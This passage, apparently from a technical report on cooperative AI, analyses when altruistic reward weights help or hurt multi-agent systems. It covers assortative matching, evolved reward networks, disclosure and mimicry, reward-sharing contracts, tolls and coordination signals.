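Altruism loses its advantage in the effort game if partners can't tell who has it. When selfish agents all choose an effort of 0.667, an agent with α = 1/3 responds with 0.722, but its partner doesn't know it is altruistic and stays at 0.667. The altruist earns 0.441, less than the 0.444 that selfish agents earn. When nearly everyone has α = 1/3 and chooses 0.75, a selfish newcomer earns 0.473, more than the 0.469 that the altruists earn. Selection therefore removes the altruism, and everyone ends up earning 0.444.

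Ely and Yilankaya, in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, prove that if selection depends only on the actions agents choose, overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. With Dekel, they later showed that overall play must also be a Nash equilibrium when preferences are hidden, in finite two-player games and under a different notion of stability. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, find that selfish preferences are stable in almost any standard setting if preferences are hidden and the population forms many separate groups.

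Selection acts on hidden altruism only where it changes what agents do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates among defectors earns 0 instead of 1 and soon disappears. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 2, 1, 1 and −2, impartial and selfish agents both hunt if they expect their partners to hunt, and both forage if they expect their partners to forage. In each equilibrium the two types earn the same, so selection favors neither. A prosocial reward that helped learners reach mutual hunting could survive there indefinitely, or be lost to random drift without harm. Selection is therefore more likely to eliminate altruism that resolves an incentive conflict than altruism that resolves a coordination failure.

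Losing altruism sometimes improves outcomes. Suppose groups of ten agents with α = 0.5 are stuck on the facility that costs 19, paying 1.9 each. A selfish newcomer to one group leaves for the facility that costs 1. The others then find it worthwhile to follow, and soon everyone in the group pays 0.1. A developer looking for the best results would find them in the groups with a selfish member, and as it copied the selfish reward, more groups would leave the expensive facility.

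### Agents that meet their own kind

Hidden altruism can survive if altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance. Theorists measure this with the index of assortativity, σ. When a new type is very rare, σ is the probability that an agent of the common type meets another of its own type, minus the probability that an agent of the rare type meets one of the common type. The index is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when each type meets only itself.

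Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences are stable when agents can't see each other's preferences but matching is assortative. The answer is *homo moralis*, the agent that gives a weight κ to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does, with κ equal to σ. To see why, let π(y, x) be the material payoff from playing y against x. If nearly everyone plays x, a rare newcomer that plays y earns on average

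(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y).

This is what a *homo moralis* with κ = σ maximises. No agent in the model tries to benefit the group, but these agents already play the strategy that would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better by playing something else.

In the effort game with k = 0.5, an index of 1/3 leads to an effort of 0.75 and a payoff of 0.469, the same as when agents can see each other's weights and meet at random. For Prisoner's Dilemmas, Alger and Weibull's 2012 version of *Homo Moralis* gives the levels of κ at which agents cooperate. When payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents defect up to κ = 1/4, cooperate from 2/3 and randomise in between. These thresholds match the fear and greed thresholds for altruism. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the two sets of thresholds differ. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at κ = 1/2 and mutual defection stops being one above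 2/3, whereas altruists can still be in a mutual-defection equilibrium even when they are impartial.

Assortative matching can also move the purchasing agents off the expensive cluster, B. A *homo moralis* leaves B when κ is above 0.2, so in a large population where everyone rents B, a new type that always rents A does better than the rest when σ is above 0.2.

Assortment has many possible causes. Under simple assumptions about inheritance, σ is 1/2 between siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings. Alger and Weibull also consider schools that teach different business values. If a share v of graduates go into business with a former schoolmate and the rest find partners at random, σ equals v. Similarly, if 30% of an AI agent's dealings are with agents from the same developer, because their customers share a platform, and the rest are with agents drawn at random from the whole market, σ is 0.3.

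A developer can't assume that more assortment always helps. Agents with *Homo moralis* or similar preferences may settle into poor equilibria, and *Comparative statics of games between relatives* (2006) shows that two relatives who each value the other's success can both end up worse off than if they were selfish. As in Milchtaich's theorem on altruism, this can't happen if their strategies are evolutionarily stable.

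The two effects combine if agents meet their own kind and can also see each other's altruism weights. In the effort game with k = 0.5, an index of 1/4 raises the stable weight from 0.33 to about 0.59. At k = −0.5, the same index is just enough to turn spite into selfishness, and a higher one produces altruism.

All these models take the matching process as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) criticises this because preferences also influence who interacts with whom. In the effort game with k = 0.5, every type earns more with a more altruistic partner. If agents can see each other's weights and turn partners down, altruists have reason to choose each other, and selfish agents are left with selfish partners. Partner choice would then create the assortment that altruism needs.

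### Evolving a reward in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested several of these ideas on learning agents. They repeatedly drew five agents from a population of 50 to play Cleanup or Harvest. Each agent learned from its own apples and fines plus an extra reward, which a small neural network (the "reward network") calculated from all five players' recent earnings. While the agents learned, an evolutionary algorithm copied and slightly altered the reward networks that had done best, so selection determined whether agents would value, ignore or resent what others earned.

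| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup, group total | Harvest, group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | Each agent has its own | About 0 | Somewhat above 400 |
| By cooperativeness | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| By cooperativeness | Each agent has its own | Very high | Very high |
| Random | All five players share one | Very high | Very high |

(A total of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible.)

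When agents were matched at random, their individual reward networks evolved to be selfish, as theory predicts. Matching agents by cooperativeness prevented selfish behavior, but only if the agents also had reward networks.

The matching was more favourable than a real market would be, because the experimenters ranked agents by their actual conduct and no agent could fake its rank. In Cleanup, they measured how often an agent had cleaned. In Harvest, they classed an agent as cooperative if it had earned less than the group's average, so they would also have classed an agent that was bad at finding apples as cooperative.

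The method in the last row of the table needed no such ranking. In each episode, all five players used the same reward network. These networks were selected for the group's total earnings, while each agent's policy was still selected for that agent's own earnings. The resulting groups did about as well as those with the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. In Cleanup, it was enough for the evolved network to make other agents' earnings rewarding. The networks evolved for Harvest were more complex, perhaps because agents there also had to keep others from taking too many apples.

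Sharing a network avoids the problem of selfish rivals without solving it. Agents with a selfish reward were never grouped with agents with a prosocial one, so they had no chance to exploit them. The method suits a developer that supplies every agent in a system, or a platform that can require all agents to use the same reward. For a developer that supplies one agent among many, the relevant results are those with random matching, where altruism did not evolve.

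### Disclosure, inspection and mimicry

An AI agent's preferences might be easier to observe than a person's. A developer could publish its agent's reward, let an auditor inspect the code and training records, or let other agents question a copy before they deal with it. None of this directly reveals an altruism weight, since even training on an exact weight doesn't guarantee that the deployed model will have it, and the developer can change the prompt or the model after the audit. Disclosure also won't affect partners' behavior unless they read it and take it into account.

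If preferences did become visible, kinds other than mild altruism could spread too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a few newcomers cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, a pattern biologists and economists call a secret handshake. They earn 3 together and 1 with the selfish majority, so they always earn more than the majority. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that if agents can see preferences and any preferences are possible, only efficient play can be stable. Even the population with α = 1/3 in the effort game is then vulnerable, because newcomers could play against its members as those members play against each other, and choose the optimal effort only among themselves.

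Visible preferences also help aggressive agents. Alger and Weibull describe a Hawk–Dove game in which two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 while the dove gets nothing. Selfish agents playing each other randomise and earn 0.67 on average. An agent known to play hawk whatever happens earns 4 from each selfish agent, whose best response is to play dove. Such agents multiply until they make up 10/13 of the population, when both types earn only 0.15 on average. A disclosure rule that let developers prove their agents were considerate would also let them prove their agents were stubborn.

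The greatest weakness of disclosure is that selfish agents can mimic altruists. An agent gains from appearing altruistic, and gains more if it is actually selfish. In the effort game, a selfish agent that passes for an altruist with α = 1/3 gets its partner to choose 0.75, chooses 0.6875 itself and earns 0.473, compared with the 0.469 it would earn if it really had α = 1/3. Its partner's payoff falls to 0.445. As mimics spread, partners learn less from the label, and once they ignore it, preferences are effectively hidden again and everyone earns 0.444.

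Inspection can prevent this if it catches enough mimics. If a mimic that is caught must then play as a known selfish agent, which earns 0.465, mimicry loses its advantage once inspectors catch slightly more than half of the mimics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the secret handshake, a mimic earns 5 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, while an honest cooperator earns 3, so inspectors must also catch more than half. Fines or exclusion from the market would lower the detection rate needed. In people, blushing or visible anger may help expose mimics because both are hard to fake, but a developer training an agent to make a good impression faces no such obstacle.

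The reliability of a signal about a partner's preferences can matter more than how often agents receive it. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a very small chance of fully seeing a partner's preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this result depends on the signal being reliable. If the signal reveals almost nothing, every strict Nash equilibrium of the material game remains stable, however often agents receive it.

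Errors in identifying partners hurt cooperative agents most when those agents are rare, because nearly every partner they meet is selfish and could be mistaken for a cooperator. Suppose cooperators in the same Prisoner's Dilemma use a test that identifies each partner's type correctly 99% of the time, and cooperate only with partners that pass. They earn less than selfish agents until they make up about 0.5% of the population. A developer with a tenth of the market could introduce such agents profitably, but one that released a handful as an experiment would see them do worse than their selfish rivals and might conclude that the idea doesn't work.

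## What a designer must know about the game, and what else could be done

A developer usually has to choose its agents' rewards before it knows exactly which game they will play, but it can learn a good deal about the game first. The most useful measurement is to start from the agents' current or likely outcome, change one agent's action while the others keep theirs, and record the change in that agent's own material payoff, a, and the total change in everyone else's, b. An agent with altruism weight α makes the change if a + αb is positive.

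If the outcome is a bad one, the signs of a and b show what altruism would do.

| a | b | Example of leaving a bad outcome | Effect of altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Gain | Cooperating with a defector in the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma (−1 and +4) | Agent leaves once α is above 1/4 |
| Gain | Loss | Two agents share a facility that costs 5, and one moves to a facility that costs 1 (+1.5 and −2.5) | Agent stays once α reaches 0.6 |
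| Loss | Loss | A purchasing agent leaves cluster B alone (−1 and −9) | No weight helps |
| Gain | Gain | Any change that benefits everyone | None needed; the agent has failed to learn |

The first row is an incentive conflict and the third is a coordination failure. In the second row, selfish agents have no problem, but making them altruistic creates one. The developer should also run the same test on the good outcome, where it wants the agents to stay. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, this test gives the greed threshold of 2/3.

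If each agent has only a few possible actions, the developer can calculate whether any agent has a better one. If the agents are neural networks, the developer can freeze all but one and retrain that one to search for a better action, although failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Measuring a game by training in it

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate how much altruism a complex game requires. They first trained selfish agents, then continued training while each agent passed a growing share of its reward to the others. They looked for the smallest share at which the group did about as well as it ever would. The test is demanding because sharing rewards has to move the agents out of a bad outcome as well as keep them in a good one.

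With seven agents in Commons Harvest, a version of the apple orchard, the group's return rose from 295 at α = 1/3 to 540 at α = 0.4. In Clean Up, the return peaked at 4,613 when α was 0.5. Higher weights brought no significant improvement in either game. In the SocialJax results for an open version of Harvest, most of the improvement also came above a weight of 0.25. The exact thresholds are uncertain because there were only five training runs per game.

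A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, although it looks like one. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, split among all five agents. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow. Even a selfish agent does better by eating green ones, because it later shares in the rewards when others eat the new green mushrooms. Agents that trained in a full group from the start missed this delayed benefit and ate red ones. Agents that first trained alone, where a green mushroom gives them the full 2, kept eating green ones as Willis and colleagues added players. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's return, so a developer who blamed selfishness would have chosen the wrong remedy.

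The researchers also mixed selfish and cooperative policies in different proportions and plotted what each kind earned. A developer can use such a plot to see how the advantage of defecting changes as more of the other agents cooperate. If it shrinks, cooperation is a strategic complement. The agents' expectations of one another then matter a great deal, and the developer may need to launch them together or give them a shared signal. If the advantage grows, cooperation is a strategic substitute, and the group may need agents in different roles rather than identical copies. Whether cooperation is a complement or a substitute also affects which altruism weights survive among rivals.

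A designer who has the plot still needs b, because altruism helps in the Stag Hunt and hurts in the cluster game, even though actions are complements in both.

### A decision between two possible games

A developer that supplies both agents in a two-agent system might have to choose between selfish agents and agents with α = 0.7. With probability p, the agents will play the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma. Otherwise, they will share facilities that cost 1 and 5.

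In the dilemma, altruism makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium and raises the total payoff from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. In the facility game, selfish agents always end up on the cheap facility, for a total cost of 1. Altruists that start on the expensive one stay there. Each perceives a cost of 2.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 4.25 if it stays and 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5 if it leaves alone. The total cost is then 5, a loss of 4 compared with selfishness. Altruism therefore pays on average if

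4p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/2.

The threshold is lower if the agents don't start locked in. Suppose each agent chooses its first facility by tossing a coin, and then one randomly chosen agent at a time may switch. Altruists then get stuck on the expensive option half the time, like the two purchasing agents, which halves the expected loss. Altruism is now better on average if 4p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

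So for any p between 1/3 and 1/2, the right choice depends on the starting state. The starting state is often the easiest fact to discover, since a developer replacing existing agents can check their records to see which facility they use.

Learning which game the agents are playing can be worth more. If p is 1/2 and the agents start locked in, neither reward is better on average, but a developer who knew the game could choose the better reward each time and gain 2 on average. With a test that identified the game correctly 80% of the time, the average gain would be 1.2.

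Two other designs do better than that test. One is a weight of 0.5, which raises the total in the dilemma from 2 to 5 and doesn't trap the agents in the facility game. It is worth 1.5 when p is 1/2, although one customer may earn nothing in the dilemma. It avoids the trap only because the expensive facility costs 5. At any price between 2 and 4, it would trap the agents where a weight of 0 would not.

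The other design is to train the agents with selfish rewards first, then raise α to 0.7. In the facility game, the agents move to the cheap facility while selfish, and altruism gives them no reason to leave it. In the dilemma, they defect until α rises and then learn to cooperate. This gains 4 in one game and loses nothing in the other, which is as good as knowing the game in advance. It would not work in a Stag Hunt where selfish agents settle on foraging and no value of α makes an agent hunt alone. It also doesn't help if a cheaper facility opens later.

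The share of agents that the developer controls can change the decision. Suppose it supplies one of two agents and the other is selfish. In the facility game, the selfish agent leaves the expensive facility and the altruist follows, so altruism does no lasting harm. In the dilemma, the altruist cooperates while its partner defects. The total payoff rises from 2 to 5, but the payoff to the developer's customer falls from 1 to 0 while the rival's rises from 1 to 5. A developer that cares about the total should therefore choose altruism at any p above 0, and one that cares only about its customer should not choose it at all. In larger populations, the total can fall before it rises as altruists become more common, so the developer needs to estimate its share of the population its agents will interact with, not just count the agents it has sold.

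### Errors about other agents' payoffs

An altruistic reward requires information about what others gain and lose. If partners don't disclose this, an agent has to estimate it from their behaviour. Random errors that have nothing to do with the agent's actions average out during training and only slow it down. (An inequity penalty is less forgiving, because an overestimate triggers one penalty and an underestimate triggers the other.)

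Systematic errors in estimating a partner's payoffs change an agent's incentives. If an agent underestimates all of these payoffs by 10%, a weight of 0.7 has the same effect as an accurately applied weight of 0.63. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, this is below the 2/3 needed for mutual cooperation, so a small bias can matter when the weight is close to a threshold. A developer can check for bias by comparing the agent's estimates with the actual payoffs of a sample of partners that agree to disclose them.

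Unlike sums of money, the benefits that different users get from a service may have no common unit. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves the price of anarchy from 1.5 to 1.625. If the players are altruists, such a change of units can also alter their behaviour, because it triples the weight they put on that player. The researchers avoid the problem by measuring welfare as the product of payoffs instead of the sum, so that a change of units cancels out. The logarithmic reward that Xu and colleagues tested in Cleanup has the same advantage.

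When estimating an agent's reward, a designer can also confuse what the agent wants for itself with its attitude to others. A cook who blocks a colleague may want to stand in that spot or may want to obstruct the colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this in a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs worked at a time. One chef was rewarded for cooking, one for delivering and one for both, and all were neutral or slightly spiteful towards their partners. The researchers estimated each chef's own reward from 1,000 recorded episodes. They then replaced one chef with an AI agent that gave a chosen weight to its partner's estimated reward.

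When they used estimates from an existing method, MAMQL, raising this weight did not help the partner and sometimes hurt it. Their own method did much better because it used observations of each chef with different partners. A chef's own reward stays the same when its partner changes, while the effect of its spite depends on what the new partner wants. The table shows the error in the partner's payoff, compared with an AI agent that knew the true rewards. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

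| Source of the estimates | Error in the partner's payoff |
|---|---|
| New method, three pairings | 0.03 |
| New method, one pairing | 0.33 |
| MAMQL, one pairing | 0.45 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis also prove that, under certain conditions, observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to identify its altruism weight exactly. Their model assumes that the agents already know one another's rewards, which is unlikely when rival developers build them. Any developer can still use the final test, which is to raise the intended weight in a simulation and check that the partner's material payoff rises.

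### Agents with different ideas of welfare

Two prosocial agents that know all the payoffs can still fail because their developers disagree about what counts as a good outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They earn 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently.

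Both agents choosing Bach gives the higher total, while both choosing Stravinsky is better for the agent that earns less. Using a shared coin toss to pick the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. If one developer wants to maximise the total and the other wants to help the worse-off agent, each agent may insist on a different concert, and both earn 0. Raising the agents' altruism weights doesn't remove either equilibrium, because an agent that switches concerts on its own hurts both agents.

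The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs usually cooperated. In games like the concert example, agents with the same idea of welfare did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners, and agents with different ideas did much worse. Some agents that punish defection also punished partners that were only following a different idea of fairness.

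Stastny and colleagues propose giving each agent a list of acceptable ideas of welfare. If its partner seems to be following another idea on the list, the agent picks again from the list instead of punishing. Coordination then failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. However, an inflexible partner always gets its way. If one developer is flexible, the other gains by listing only its favourite idea, but both lose if neither is flexible. Choosing a list is therefore a game of Chicken. Developers can avoid this game by agreeing on a common standard before deployment. This should be easy in symmetric games, because every impartial standard accepts a fair coin toss.

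### Sharing rewards by contract

The table compares several designs in the two games from the decision example, when the agents start out defecting or on the expensive facility.

| Design | What it requires | Dilemma: total payoff (best 6) | Facilities: total cost (best 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight of 0.7 | Others' payoffs | 6 | 5 |
| Contract to pass on 41% of payoffs | Binding agreement and a common currency | 6 | 5 |
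| Payment by marginal contribution | The total with each agent absent | 6 | 5 |
| Charge for the bad action | Knowledge of which action is bad, and power to charge for it | 6 | 1 |
| Shared signal, selfish agents | A known better outcome and a common channel | 2 | 1 |
| Shared signal and α = 0.7 | Others' payoffs, a known better outcome and a common channel | 6 | 1 |

Under the contract, each firm keeps 59% of its payoff and passes the rest to the other. A selfish agent then makes the same choices as an altruist with α = 0.7, because the other firm's payoff counts 0.41/0.59 as much as its own. Unlike altruism, the contract gives even self-interested developers a reason to take part, since each earns 3 in the dilemma instead of 1. But it also reproduces the lock-in, because each firm pays 2.5 on the expensive facility and would pay 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 5, or about 2.6, if it alone left.

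In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the smallest transfers that make cooperation each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In one example, three agents form a circle, and each can give up 1 unit of reward to provide 3 to the next agent. If each agent shares equally with both others, it can keep at most 60% of its own reward for cooperation to remain the best choice. If it shares only with the agent whose choice affects it, it can keep up to 75%. A designer who knows which agents affect each other can therefore let them keep more of their own reward.

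The calculation requires the payoffs for every combination of actions. With 20 agents and two actions each, that means more than ten million conditions. Some agents may also refuse to sign an agreement to share rewards. In Chicken, for example, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign.

Agents can instead learn how much of their reward to share. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward. From time to time it tries a slightly different division, and if results get worse, it moves the other way. The rule comes from an estimate of the price of anarchy near the agents' current behaviour, and using it only requires agents to broadcast their rewards. In a traffic network where a new shortcut lengthens four selfish drivers' commutes from 65 to 80 minutes, drivers that learned to share came close to the best possible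 average commute. In Cleanup, agents that learned to share earned more in total than selfish agents and took turns cleaning, while among agents trained on the group's total reward, two of the five did all the cleaning.

But an estimate that covers only nearby behaviour can miss a much better outcome further away. Results also don't get worse when a group stays in a bad equilibrium, so this method may not move the agents out of it.

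### Marginal contributions and other designed payoffs

A platform that decides what agents receive can charge each one for the cost its presence adds. Rahn and Schäfer, in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, call a game with such charges a social contribution game. In symbols, agent i pays

C(s) − C(s without i).

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so the agent minimises the total cost, just as an impartial agent would. Adding altruism changes nothing, because the other agents' charges plus any cost the charges leave uncovered equal that second term. Unlike the plain group total, this kind of reward subtracts what would have happened anyway, which removes much of the noise that makes credit assignment hard. The reward requires an estimate of the total with the agent absent, which a developer with a good simulator can get by running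 it again without the agent.

However, it doesn't prevent lock-in. When two agents share the facility that costs 5, neither adds anything to the total cost by being there, so each pays 0. An agent that moved to the cheap facility would add 1, so both stay, no matter how much the shared facility costs.

Rahn and Schäfer use these games to bound the harm altruism can do. If every agent's ordinary cost is at most the cost its presence adds to the total, a smoothness bound for the social contribution game also holds for the original game at any mix of altruism weights between 0 and 1. For linear congestion games, this gives a bound of 17/3, or about 5.67, even if each agent cares about some agents more than others. The facility game fails the condition, because each agent's cost is 2.5 but its presence adds 0. A developer can check this condition before relying on the bound.

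If one organisation owns all the agents, it doesn't have to base their rewards on individual payoffs at all. In *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, Singh and Brown (2026) study agents that choose resources but can't all see what the others choose. The designer needs to know how welfare depends on the number of agents at a resource and which agents can see which others, but not the exact resources or the options each agent will have.

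They prove that when each extra agent at a resource adds more than the one before, the best guarantee comes from agents that ignore one another. For example, suppose a resource of value v produces v with one agent and 3v with two. Two agents share a resource of value 1, and another of value 1.9 is free. An agent rewarded for its marginal contribution gets 2 by staying and 1.9 by leaving, so it stays and the total remains 3. An agent that looks only at the resources' values leaves, the other follows, and the total rises to 5.7.

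Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions works better in set-cover games, where only the first agent at a resource adds anything. The usual guarantee of half the optimal welfare still holds as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other.

### Charges for particular actions

Tolls change agents' payoffs without access to their rewards, but whoever sets the tolls must be able to observe and charge for the relevant actions. In the dilemma, a charge slightly above 2 for defecting makes cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent whatever its partner does. In the facility game, a charge slightly above 0.25 for using the expensive facility is enough to make agents with α = 0.7 leave it. Once the agents have changed their behaviour, nobody pays either charge.

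These charges work because the designer knows which outcome it wants. A toll that charges each user for the harm they currently cause has the same weakness as altruism. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that when individual agents are large enough to affect congestion, this toll gives a worse price of anarchy than no toll.

A designer that knows little about the network can choose tolls that never increase congestion, but *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) finds that such tolls bring only modest improvements in the worst case. How well tolls work also depends on how much users mind paying. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) notes that charging each driver for the delay they cause no longer produces the best traffic pattern when drivers value time differently.

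### Signals that move a group together

Every method that works by changing one agent's incentives has trouble when a lone move hurts everybody. A shared signal avoids this by telling all the agents to move at once. The two altruists on the expensive facility would need very little persuading. If one of them believes that the other will follow the signal with probability q, leaving is better when

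0.25 · (1 − q) < 4.85 · q, or q > 0.05.

The left side is the perceived loss from leaving alone, and the right side is the perceived gain from leaving together, each multiplied by its probability. A message is therefore enough to get the agents to leave even if they consider it only 5% likely to work.

A signal can also assign roles to agents. In a three-agent game that Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. A weight of 1/3 makes each of these outcomes an equilibrium but doesn't determine which agent may defect. With a signal that identifies this agent, all three can keep 60% of their rewards. Without one, the contract has to single out an agent, and each can keep only 27%.

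The sender of the signal must know a better outcome, and each agent must have a reason to follow the signal when it expects the others to. Asking selfish agents to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet the second condition, because an agent that expects its partner to cooperate still does better by defecting.
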